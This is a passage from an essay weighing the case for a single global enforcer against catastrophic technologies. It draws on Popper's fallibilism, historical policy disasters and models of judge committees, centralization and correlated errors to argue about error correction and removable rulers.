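The physicist David Deutsch turned the idea into a test of institutions, which he named Popper's criterion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he writes that good political institutions make it as easy as possible to detect that a ruler or policy is a mistake, and to remove either without violence. The blog post *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Deutsch explains how Plato's question encourages tyranny. If the aim of politics is to put the right rulers in power, then once they are in power,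 anyone who opposes them opposes what is right. People who had worked hard to give a sole enforcer good values could be tempted to reason the same way about its opponents.

In one respect the criterion favors concentrated power. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the physicist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that the United States fails to meet the criterion because Congress can stop a president from trying the policy that voters chose, so voters never learn whether it works. Deutsch agrees that this is a serious defect. He says that American checks and balances spread responsibility so widely that nobody is ever to blame, while the British system concentrates blame on the government. A sole enforcer would have nobody else to blame for its failures, but that would help only if the public could act on its judgment of them.

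The blog post adds that democracies are good at removing bad leaders but poor at removing bad policies, so people also need the power to leave. Nobody could leave the territory of a global enforcer.

### Small reforms and large ones

Popper also contrasts "piecemeal" reform, which tackles the most urgent evils one institution at a time, with "Utopian" reform, which rebuilds society according to a blueprint. A new court or form of insurance that goes wrong does limited damage, and people can adjust it. Rebuilding a whole society inconveniences many people for many years, so the planners have to ignore many complaints. They begin by suppressing unreasonable objections and inevitably suppress reasonable ones too. Even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether a measure works, because people who fear authority don't complain to it. The project will also outlast its founders, and their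 successors may want something else.

A global enforcer is not obviously Utopian in this sense. Popper wanted worldwide institutions to protect against international crime, and thought the engineering problems "really not so difficult". An enforcer with a short list of prohibitions would fight an urgent evil and leave the rest of society alone. But it would lack the chance to make a mistake without great harm and try again, which is what Popper values most in small reforms. The first version would cover the whole world, and people would have to build it before they had seen the threat.

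In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) objects that Popper offers a false choice, since people can also tackle linked problems together without rebuilding everything. Alexander compares societies to climbers. A climber who takes only small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one stands across the valley. The objection has some force for dangerous technology. If one release of a pathogen can kill billions, small national reforms may never add up to protection.

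Alexander nevertheless agrees with Popper that nobody has the knowledge to plan a whole society, and cites the Soviet Union's attempt to do so. Factories there had to make as many coffins as the plan specified, even if fewer people died. The plan also rewarded factories for using more raw materials, and in 1957 Khrushchev complained that chandeliers had become heavy enough to tear out of the ceiling.

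### Values that later generations reject

The argument so far would also apply to a tax office, but it matters more for an enforcer because a whole society can make a serious moral mistake without noticing. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that present-day Western societies are probably guilty of a moral catastrophe. He defines this as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that is large in scale and for which responsibility extends far beyond a few leaders.

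He gives two reasons. One is inductive. Nearly every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Nothing suggests that the present generation is the first to get everything right.

The other reason is that a society can be wrong in many ways. It may be mistaken about who has moral standing, how harshly it should punish, or what it owes to the poor and to the future. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure, on each of 15 independent questions, that current practice is not catastrophic. The chance that none of the 15 practices is catastrophic is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

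That figure depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If they were mutually exclusive, as punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently are, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 54 percent to 75 percent (15 × 5). If the 15 judgments were either all right or all wrong, it would fall to 5 percent. Williams also assumes that moral questions have right answers. Someone who denies this can still accept a weaker version of the argument, that people will probably come to reject some of their current values and will then want to be able to change course.

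Williams doesn't think a society can protect itself by playing safe, because it may be making either of two opposite mistakes, such as fighting too many wars or failing to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people find the mistake sooner, and institutions flexible enough to correct it. Laws could include sunset clauses, for example, which end a policy unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it. He concedes that drastic measures taken for the sake of progress might later need reversing too.

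### An enforcer installed in 1850

Suppose somebody had set up a sole enforcer in 1850 and given it the values of the day. Americans then held about 3.2 million people in slavery. That September the US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act, under which anyone who helped an escaped slave risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. Russian landowners held more than 20 million serfs. No country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893.

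An enforcer that took American law as its standard would have returned fugitive slaves from Canada, where thousands actually found refuge. If charged with preventing mass violence, it could also have classed abolitionists as plotters. Nat Turner's slave rebellion had killed about 55 white people in 1831, and many Southerners regarded antislavery pamphlets as incitement to further revolts. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned sacks of them. John Brown's armed raid in 1859 would have seemed to prove the enforcer right. The enforcer would have prevented the Civil War, which killed roughly 700,000 soldiers, but slavery would have continued.

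In 1861 Congress tried to make the same policy permanent by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred any later amendment on the matter. The states never ratified it. Williams understands why Congress hoped to keep the peace this way, but thinks that a disastrous war was better than making the policy irrevocable, and that even supporters of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong.

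The outcome of the thought experiment depends on who builds the enforcer. By 1850 Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire, and a British enforcer might have freed American slaves 15 years early, since the power to impose bad values everywhere can also impose good ones. But Britain also ruled India without the consent of its people, and its enforcer would presumably have treated Indian independence as a threat to order. Reformers would have won abolition early but perhaps lost their other causes for as long as the enforcer lasted.

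Bostrom's restriction to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns would avoid much of this. A ban on destroying cities is unlikely to look like a moral mistake in 2200. But the restriction would still need interpretation. In 1850, whether a very large majority condemned slave revolts would have depended on whether slaves were counted. An enforcer that took no position on an injustice could also preserve it by stopping every uprising against it. A list of banned acts therefore reduces the danger from mistaken values only if it stays short, and even then does not remove it.

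### When criticism counts as a threat

An enforcer that treats critics as suspects loses the information it needs to discover its mistakes. Suppose a rule seriously harms 10 million people, and one in a hundred of them would complain publicly if it were safe. The enforcer would hear 100,000 complaints if people could speak freely. If fear of arrest deters 99 percent of those who would complain, it hears 1,000. A rule that harmed only 100,000 people would also produce 1,000 complaints if people could speak freely, so the enforcer could mistake a disaster for a minor problem. It could correct for this if it knew what share of critics it was deterring, but to measure that it would have to let some people speak safely.

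Repression can also make evidence against a rule look like evidence for it. A harmful rule creates opponents. If the enforcer counts them as potential plotters, the harm appears in its statistics as a rising threat. The enforcer may respond with stricter enforcement, which creates more opponents. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a related pattern in present-day AI systems. They worry most about failures that weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise have caught them, for example when an organization keeps a human reviewer who no longer has the time or evidence to disagree.

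The mistake is easy to make because some dissenters really are dangerous. Members of the apocalyptic residual would presumably criticize the enforcer too. But the base rates are as lopsided here as they were for alarms. If a tenth of humanity disliked some rule, and so did all 8,000 plotters, only one critic in 100,000 would be a plotter.

### Competence in pursuit of a bad goal

In *Beware Competent World Govt* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson warns that the danger of world government grows as government improves. Existing forms of government seem to become less competent and less accountable as they get bigger, so a world government built on them would probably not last long. Hanson invented futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks it might be competent enough to run the world, in which case the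 outcome would depend on the goal.

Hanson writes that a world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals, even as cultural drift shrank humanity comfortably toward extinction. With a goal that could not be met if civilization collapsed, the same system might get people to the stars. The markets would not reveal that a goal was bad, because they would show only which policies served it badly.

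Hanson's scenario is also a problem for the fallibilists. Its residents are content, so they have no complaints to suppress, and they might never want to dismiss their government even if they could vote it out at any time. Free criticism and removable rulers correct errors that somebody notices and objects to, so they could fail to correct a slow decline that everyone enjoys.

### Two disasters and a correction

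The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko taught that crops could pass on characteristics they had acquired from their surroundings, and dismissed genetics as bourgeois pseudoscience. Stalin's support made his doctrine politically dangerous to dispute. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs.

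The research continued abroad. American farmers planted hybrid corn that geneticists had developed, used more fertilizer, and more than doubled their yields between the 1930s and 1960. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in 1953. By 1955 the Soviet government was buying hybrid seed from Iowa, and about 300 Soviet scientists had signed a letter against Lysenko. Leading physicists backed them, and the state needed its physicists for nuclear weapons. Even so, Lysenko kept Khrushchev's favor and lost control of his institute only in 1965, after party leaders removed Khrushchev.

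If one authority had banned genetics everywhere in 1948, nobody could have compared Soviet harvests with Iowa's. People would still have seen poor crops, but officials could have blamed them on weather or sabotage, as they often did.

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 shows what can happen when a government punishes the person who reports a mistake. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and had them plant crops far too densely, a method partly inspired by Lysenko. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the later official figure was 200 million. The state based its grain demands on the inflated numbers. When the crop fell to 170 million tonnes in 1959, the state took about 40 percent of it and exported more than 4 million tonnes.

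In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao privately about the Leap's failures. Party leaders had been preparing to moderate the policy, but Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "right opportunists" that targeted more than 3 million people. Officials learned not to report hunger, and the Leap resumed. The 1960 harvest was only about 144 million tonnes, and that year was the deadliest. The leadership did not begin a serious retreat until November 1960, some 16 months after the letter. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

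The economist Amartya Sen has contrasted this with India, which has had no comparable famine since independence, and he credits opposition parties and a free press for the difference. Sen has also pointed out that ordinary hunger long killed more people in India than in China. Removable rulers seem to have been much better at stopping a sudden disaster than at ending a chronic one.

China later corrected its farm policy without a revolution or an election. From 1978 some villages, most famously in Anhui province, let households farm their own plots and keep what remained after meeting a quota. National leaders first tolerated the practice and then spread it, and by the end of 1983 nearly all farm households worked this way. Grain output rose from about 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984, helped by higher state prices and more fertilizer. According to The National Interest's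 *Popper's Return Engagement*, three Chinese scholars at a 1987 conference in Wuhan praised the leadership for giving up Utopian social engineering in favor of Popper's piecemeal kind, but did not mention his criticism of closed societies.

The change took more than knowing that household farming worked. Anhui had tried it in 1961 with good results, but Mao stopped it the following year. By 1978 Mao was dead, and his successors could blame the old policy on others. They could also see how far China had fallen behind. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore that autumn and came home impressed by both. So a government that its people cannot dismiss can correct a huge mistake, especially if it lets some regions experiment. But the correction in China needed a ruler's death and the example of richer neighbors, whereas a global machine enforcer might run indefinitely and would have no neighbors.

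### Could a wise enforcer criticize itself?

Mao was intolerant of criticism, but a defender of the sole enforcer can reply that a wiser ruler would look for its own mistakes. Institutions sometimes pay people to argue against them. Mill notes that the Catholic Church, which he considered the most intolerant of churches, heard a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. A superhuman machine might do much better, because it could generate stronger objections than any human critic and consider them without vanity or fear of losing office.

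Mill's test case is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, an absolute ruler whom he considered as wise, just and kind as any in history. Marcus still persecuted the Christians. He believed reverence for the accepted gods held society together, saw that the new religion undermined it, and concluded that he had a duty to suppress it. Mill thought Marcus had every justification later persecutors would claim. His wisdom did not prevent this mistake, because he judged Christianity by the beliefs it challenged.

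Self-criticism works best when a mistake conflicts with something else the ruler believes or observes. A machine that was wrong about how a virus spreads would eventually see data that contradicted it, but one that was wrong about whose suffering matters might never see such data, because it would judge every objection by the same mistaken standard. It could take those objections more seriously by giving some weight to moral views it thinks false. That would be an improvement on Marcus, and a good reason to prefer a self-critical enforcer to a dogmatic one.

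If a global enforcer reported that it had considered every objection to a rule and found the rule sound, people outside could not tell an honest review from a rationalization unless they could examine its reasoning and overrule it. A wise enforcer would know this, so it would have a reason to let others remove it. Some designs for correctable machines are meant to work this way.

### When the first mistake is the last

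The most serious objection to the fallibilist argument is that trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. A society that lets people experiment and then corrects its rules will do well as long as each mistake leaves it able to learn. If one release of a pathogen can kill everyone, there is no second trial. The open society's ability to correct itself afterward, its great advantage over an enforcer, is then worthless in the case that matters most. Past success proves little, because only a civilization that had not yet drawn a black ball could look back on a good record. Building also takes longer than destroying. Patel put a version of this objection to Deutsch, taken from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks what will happen when a new kind of bomb costs 60,000 dollars. An online commentary on one of Deutsch's talks, *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, likewise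 objects that finding and correcting errors does little against existential risks.

Deutsch replies that plagues once killed a third or more of whole populations, and that at any time in the past 2 million years a 10-kilometer asteroid would have finished off humanity. Today, he says, such an asteroid would just mean higher taxes. He doubts that people could end civilization even if they tried, and expects that the survivors of a nuclear war would resolve never to repeat it. He also rejects Bostrom's urn, because he thinks the number of black balls is not fixed and every white ball removes some of them. A vaccine technology, for example, can make a future pathogen survivable. More generally, Deutsch told John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that all evils come from lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics limit how much knowledge people can create.

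The reply depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose each new technology has a 1 percent chance of ending civilization. The chance of surviving 100 technologies is then 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1 percent. Now suppose, as Deutsch does, that each success makes the next technology safer. If the risk shrinks by 2 percent each time, from 1 percent to 0.98 percent and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 61 percent. If it shrinks by only 0.5 percent each time, the chance is about 13 percent. Deutsch gives no rate, and some inventions make later ones more dangerous, as cheap DNA synthesis does for engineered viruses. The asteroid example shows that knowledge protects people from nature, but it is weak evidence about what they may do to one another.

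Deutsch does not claim that safety is guaranteed. He tells Patel that the next ball could be the black one, though he considers every argument that it will be fallacious. In *The Bright Side*, he writes that when people try to improve things and fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time". By adding "in time", he concedes a good deal, because knowledge that arrives after the pathogen is useless. He also accepts, in principle, that it could be reasonable to halt research that makes pathogens more dangerous until laboratories are secure enough, although he suspects that a blanket halt would be unnecessary and would apply the wrong standard. This kind of fallibilism allows prevention, because people can criticize a plan before anyone carries it out, and they can learn from near misses, small tests and other people's accidents.

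The objection is also narrower than it appears, because only extinction or a collapse with no recovery makes correction impossible. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation, and that would leave nearly 7 billion people to learn from it. For most of the disasters he has in mind, then, the problem with trial and error is that 1.2 billion people would die for one lesson. That is reason enough to prevent such disasters, but it is a different argument from the claim that nobody would be left.

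If an enforcer that nobody can remove had the wrong values, creating it would be the kind of mistake the objection is about. People would have to get its values right on the first attempt. Human extinction would be more final, since people living under a bad enforcer might one day escape it. But the fact that some errors are final isn't enough to justify an irremovable enforcer. A fatal invention would also have to be more likely than a bad enforcer, or so much worse that the difference in likelihood doesn't matter.

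The objection succeeds for weapons whose first use could be fatal, and some authority has to act on predictions about them. The fallibilist argument still applies to how much that authority may forbid, who may dispute its reasons, and how its mandate ends. Williams's sunset clauses could make an enforcer's powers expire unless the public renewed them. The clauses would work only if somebody could make the enforcer accept a vote against renewal.

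## One decision maker or several: how the arrangement changes the errors

A sole enforcer might leave each case to one judge, let any of several judges order an arrest, or wait until all of them agree. The choice changes how often the enforcer detains harmless people and how often it misses plotters, even if each judge is no more accurate. The choice also matters in a world without a sole enforcer, since states that can each act alone are like several judges who can each order an arrest.

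Governments make both kinds of mistake. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) uses organizational economics to examine two failures of American intelligence. The agencies did not prevent the September 11 attacks, and they wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. A reform that made agencies quicker to act on weak signs would help prevent attacks like September 11, but it would make false alarms like the one over Iraq's weapons more likely.

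### Three judges and three rules

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) models organizations whose members make mistakes when they approve or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a lower office passes the projects it approves to a higher office, which makes the final decision. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can go to the other. If each office or firm approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The second probability is higher unless p is 0 or 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones.

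*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees of n members, which accept a project when at least k approve. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity (k = n), and a polyarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires only one vote (k = 1).

The model applies to policing if "accept a project" becomes "act against a suspect". Acting against a plotter is then a good project, and acting against a harmless person is a bad one. Suppose that each of three judges condemns 1 percent of harmless people and clears 5 percent of plotters, and that their mistakes are independent. The last two columns of the table apply the rates to 8 billion people, of whom 8,000 are plotters.

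| Rule | False positives | Misses | Harmless people held | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 1% | 5% | 80 million | 400 |
| Any one of three may act | 2.97% | 0.0125% | 238 million | 1 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2.4 million | 58 |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 14.3% | 8,000 | 1,141 |

If any one judge can act alone, a harmless person stays free only when all three clear them, which happens 97.03 percent of the time (0.99³). A plotter escapes only when all three judges err (0.05³). If all three must agree to act, a harmless person is condemned only when all three err (0.01³), but a plotter goes free if even one judge errs (1 − 0.95³). Under majority rule, either kind of error takes at least two mistakes. Majority rule produces about 34 times fewer false positives and 7 times fewer misses than a single judge, while each of the other two rules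 reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Five judges deciding by majority would do better still, with 0.001 percent false positives and 0.12 percent misses. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organization could easily reach perfect decisions if judging cost nothing. But extra judges help only if they err on different cases, and judges who work for the same enforcer may err on the same ones.

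Each judgment takes resources, and a hierarchy needs fewer of them than a committee. If each judge sees only the people whom the previous one condemned, screening 8 billion people takes about 8.1 billion judgments, compared with 24 billion for a committee of three. But the hierarchy takes longer, because its judges work one after another. When someone could use a weapon within hours, the enforcer might need a committee whose members vote simultaneously, even though it requires more judgments.

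The best rule requires the smallest number of votes that makes acting worthwhile on the evidence. In the example, a vote to act multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 95 (0.95/0.01), and a vote to clear divides them by about 20 (0.99/0.05). If the initial chance is one in a million, a person whom two judges condemn and one clears has about one chance in 2,200 of being a plotter. If only one judge condemns them, the chance is about one in 4.1 million. Majority rule is therefore best if missing a plotter is between 2,200 and 4.1 million times as bad as detaining a harmless person. Below that range, all three judges should have to vote to act, and above it, one vote should be enough.

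If a life in detention is as bad as a death, the range includes a plotter who would kill a million people but not one who would kill 10 million. If a weapon could kill all 8 billion people, the enforcer should, under the formula, detain even those whom all three judges clear, so adding good judges would not remove its grounds for locking up everybody.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) offers a simpler test, which is to ask what an organization would do if two reviewers disagreed. If it would go ahead anyway, a second review of something the first reviewer approved is pointless. If two of the judges in the example disagreed, the chance that the suspect is a plotter would be about 1 in 208,000. An enforcer guarding against plots that would each kill a million people would act on those odds, so it would see no reason to grant an appeal.

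No rule in the table is safe enough if one missed plotter could kill everyone. Even when any one of the three judges can act alone, the chance of missing at least one of the 8,000 plotters is 63 percent.

### Rash action and paralysis

Letting anyone act has a danger that grows with the number of people who can. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want to serve the common good and can each take some action without the others' consent. Each estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action then depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. If each of N agents has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is

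1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the agents' errors. Each agent then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive and acting. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly fits this pattern. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and UN inspectors wanted more time, but the United States and its allies were able to go ahead without their agreement. The weapons the inspectors were looking for turned out not to exist. The fit is only partial because the curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good, and governments also had interests of their own.

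The curse also strengthens the argument for an enforcer, because it means a disaster can happen without malice. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published the mechanism because they thought nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments were thought to know the secret, and each had decided to keep it. An enforcer might therefore have to restrain well-meaning people as well as the apocalyptic residual.

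In principle, agents who know about the curse can counter it in several ways. They can demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and the more agents there are, the stronger it should be. They can hold a majority vote. They can also let one of them decide for the group. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias toward action, though it would not correct that person's own mistakes. In the table, one judge condemns fewer harmless people than three judges who can each act alone, but a majority of the three does better than either. The curse is therefore a reason to decide jointly, but a single ruler is not the only way to do that or the most accurate one.

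Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them toward a better balance. An online response, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats the historical record as the better guide. But most of the famous mavericks published or argued something, so their record gives little support to letting any state bomb a foreign laboratory it suspects.

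Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member now decides. Their political example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, as Russia and China did over Syria.

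From 1652 a single deputy could dissolve Poland's parliament and void everything the session had passed. Only one parliament passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. A unanimity rule becomes unworkable as the number of members grows. If 200 states had to agree before anyone could stop a plotter, and each independently recognized real plotters 95 percent of the time, they would act against about one real plotter in 28,500.

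### The worst-policed state

The three judges in the table all examine the same suspects, whereas each state generally polices only its own territory. If a state misses a plot there, other states may not get a chance to catch it. When a weapon's effects cross borders, the world is safe only if every state stops the plots on its own territory.

Suppose that in a given year 199 states each have a 0.01 percent chance of missing a catastrophic plot on their territory, and one badly policed state has a 10 percent chance. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

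1 − 0.9999¹⁹⁹ × 0.9 = 11.8 percent

Most of the risk comes from the last state. If it also had a 0.01 percent chance, the total would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 2.0 percent. If instead the other 199 states had no risk and the last state stayed as it was, the total would still be 10 percent.

The risk is greater if plotters can travel. Bostrom observes that biosecurity rules already vary so much between countries that bad actors could "shop around" for lax ones. Suppose there is one plot in each state, so that the percentages above are the chances of missing a single plot. If ten of the other plotters moved to the badly policed state, the risk would rise from 11.8 percent to about 69 percent.

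This is probably the strongest argument for a single authority, but the benefit comes entirely from improving policing where it is worst. An enforcer that only averaged out the quality of policing would have a 0.06 percent chance of a miss in every territory, and the world would face an 11.3 percent risk, almost the same as before. One that missed 0.1 percent everywhere would increase the risk to 18 percent. The enforcer could still improve on the divided world without matching the best states, as long as its chance of a miss in each territory stayed below about 0.063 percent, six times the rate of the 199 good states.

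Anything else that brought the bad state up to standard would achieve the same 2.0 percent. Other governments could offer it money, equipment and trained police, or threaten to cut off its trade. This would probably work on a poor or disorganized state. A rich state that refuses on principle to watch its citizens is harder to influence, and Bostrom also has such a state in mind.

Divided territory affects false positives differently, because the harm they do stays within one state's borders. If one of 200 states detains far too many people, only its own residents suffer. A global enforcer with the same threshold would impose the same harm on the residents of all 200.

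### The same average with wider swings

Concentrating authority also makes the quality of government more variable. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares rulers to investment managers who each look after an equal share of a society's wealth. If nobody can reliably tell good managers from bad in advance, handing everything to one manager leaves the expected return unchanged but makes the actual return much more volatile.

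Suppose each ruler has an 80 percent chance of being competent. If one ruler governs the world, there is a 20 percent chance that the whole world is badly governed. If ten independent rulers govern a tenth each, a fifth of the world is still badly governed on average, but the chance that the whole world is badly governed falls to one in 10 million, and the chance that at least half of it is badly governed is 3.3 percent. The chance that the whole world is well governed also falls, from 80 percent under one ruler to 11 percent under ten.

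Sah mentions Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung Hee's South Korea as centralized states that did very well, and Idi Amin's Uganda as one that did very badly. In the four decades before 1991, most developing countries had highly centralized governments, and most of these countries performed poorly, though people often cite Singapore and South Korea as evidence that poor countries need strong rulers.

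Wider swings do lasting damage if a society that falls below some threshold cannot easily recover. Sah gives the example of a country that loses its credit rating and then has to shelve projects for years because borrowing is too expensive. A bad dictator can do enough harm in a few years to hold a country back for many more. If civilization collapsed for good whenever at least half of it was badly governed, and new rulers took over each generation, it would have an 11 percent chance of lasting ten generations with one ruler at a time and a 72 percent chance with ten at a time.

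Sah does not claim that the average is the same under both systems, and a defender of concentrated authority could argue that people would choose one ruler much more carefully than ten. In the example, the single ruler would need about a 97 percent chance of being competent in each generation to match the ten ordinary rulers. Imperial China, which gave vast powers to a few officials, spent two thousand years developing elaborate ways of selecting them. But Sah argues that once people understand a selection system, more of the winners owe their success to coaching, and that nobody can foresee which qualities a society will need next. A larger group of rulers is more likely to include someone who has those qualities.

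The advantage of many rulers depends on good government in one place making up for bad government in another, which it can't do for some catastrophic threats. If one badly run territory is enough for a pathogen to escape and kill everyone, the outcome depends on the worst ruler, not the average. If each ruler independently has a 20 percent chance of being incompetent, the chance that at least one of ten is incompetent is 89 percent, so dividing authority makes such a disaster more likely. Dividing authority does protect people from tyranny and mistaken values, whose harm falls mostly on a ruler's own subjects. A single global enforcer is supposed to prevent the catastrophes, but it might become tyrannical or impose mistaken values on everyone.

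### Bad rulers who choose their successors

So far each generation has drawn its rulers afresh. Often, however, the people in power choose who comes next. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, model an organization in which a good chief appoints a good manager with probability q₁, and a bad chief does so with a lower probability, q₂. In the long run, the share of the time that a good chief is in office is

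q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.4, the share is 80 percent. In a decentralized organization with two managers, each manager chooses their own successor. Both managers are good 64 percent of the time and both are bad 4 percent of the time. In a centralized organization of the same size, the chief fills both posts. The average number of good managers is the same, but both are good 68 percent of the time and both are bad 8 percent of the time. The relative difference in the chance that all managers are bad grows quickly with size. With ten managers, that chance is one in 10 million if each chooses a successor, but about one in 830 if a single chief appoints everyone.

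The formula also gives a reason to worry less about how well good rulers choose successors and more about what happens after a bad ruler. Popper's criterion amounts to a demand for a high q₂, the chance that a good ruler follows a bad one. Suppose good rulers choose good successors 99 percent of the time (q₁ = 0.99), while bad rulers let a good successor through only 1 percent of the time (q₂ = 0.01). Good rulers then hold office only half the time, because a run of bad ones lasts 100 terms on average. Raising q₁ to 0.999 would increase their share to 91 percent. An election that gave a good candidate an even chance of following a bad ruler would raise q₂ to 0.5 and their share to 98 percent.

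Sah and Stiglitz assume that q₂ is greater than zero, so every bad run eventually ends. A sole enforcer might violate that assumption. If bad rulers never let a good one follow them, bad rule becomes permanent with the first bad appointment, which comes after 100 terms on average when q₁ is 0.99.

### What the center gains from coordination

These models leave out coordination, the main practical argument for central control. Lenin hoped that all of society would become "a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners expected collective farms to gain more from coordination than they lost from weaker incentives. Sah replies that coordination depends on communication, which distorts information, and causes delay, because each decision has to wait for others. Both problems would be serious for an enforcer that had only hours to respond.

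Better technology may reduce a central decision maker's errors. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens this objection, because it can put local knowledge into a form that others can use and can process far more of it. Central control would then become more feasible and more efficient. But a bad ruler would be no easier to remove, so Sah's point about volatility would still apply.

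In police work, the largest gain might come from combining evidence. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each judge passes on only a yes or a no, without the evidence behind it. Suppose three agencies each hold a different clue about the same person, and each clue is 100 times more common among plotters than among others. Starting from one in a million, each agency would estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 that the person is a plotter, and might close the file. Someone who saw all three clues would estimate about one in two. Something like this happened before September 11. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask to have him put on a watchlist until August 2001.

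Three judges who never talk can all miss a plotter whom one well-informed judge would catch. Separate agencies can share files without merging. They often guard their files, but an authority above them could order them to share. However, Sah notes that people who discuss the same data tend to adjust their interpretations to match the group's, even when they gain nothing by conforming. An enforcer could pool the evidence and still have its judges reach their verdicts separately, but a mistake in the shared file would mislead all of them.

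## Why many branches of one enforcer fail together

A global enforcer would need regional branches, thousands of human or machine reviewers, and inspectors to check the reviewers' work. If their mistakes were independent, as in the example of the three judges, hardly any would get past all of them. But branches of one organization share files, software, manuals and training, so they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors. Using one method everywhere creates a monoculture, in which the method's faults also appear everywhere. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

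### What a hundred similar judges are worth

Suppose an enforcer asks n judges how dangerous someone is and averages their answers. Independent errors partly cancel out, and the average has only 1/n of the variance of a single judge's answer. Errors that the judges share don't cancel. If r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the group is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent judges:

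effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, 100 judges count as about three (100/30.7 = 3.26). Hiring 900 more would raise the figure only to 3.33, because it can never exceed 1/r. Lowering r to 0.1 would help much more, since the original 100 judges would then count as about nine.

For reviewers who simply answer yes or no, engineers' models of backup equipment are more useful. These models allow for a common cause that disables every backup at once. Suppose each reviewer wrongly condemns 0.1 percent of harmless people, and a tenth of those errors have a cause that affects every reviewer, such as a false entry in a shared database. The chance that two reviewers both condemn the same harmless person is then

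0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

If the two reviewers were independent, the chance that both make the same error would be 0.001², or one in a million, so the shared causes make joint errors about 100 times as common. Among 8 billion people, two independent reviewers would both condemn 8,000 harmless people, while two with these shared causes would both condemn about 806,000. A third reviewer would reduce that to 800,000, and adding more would not reduce it further.

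In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint assessment that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They had relied almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. Because the agencies shared this source, their agreement added little evidence for the claim.

The common-cause model also assumes that errors occur at random, but plotters would look for them. Someone who found a disguise that fooled one branch could use it against all the others.

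### The CrowdStrike outage

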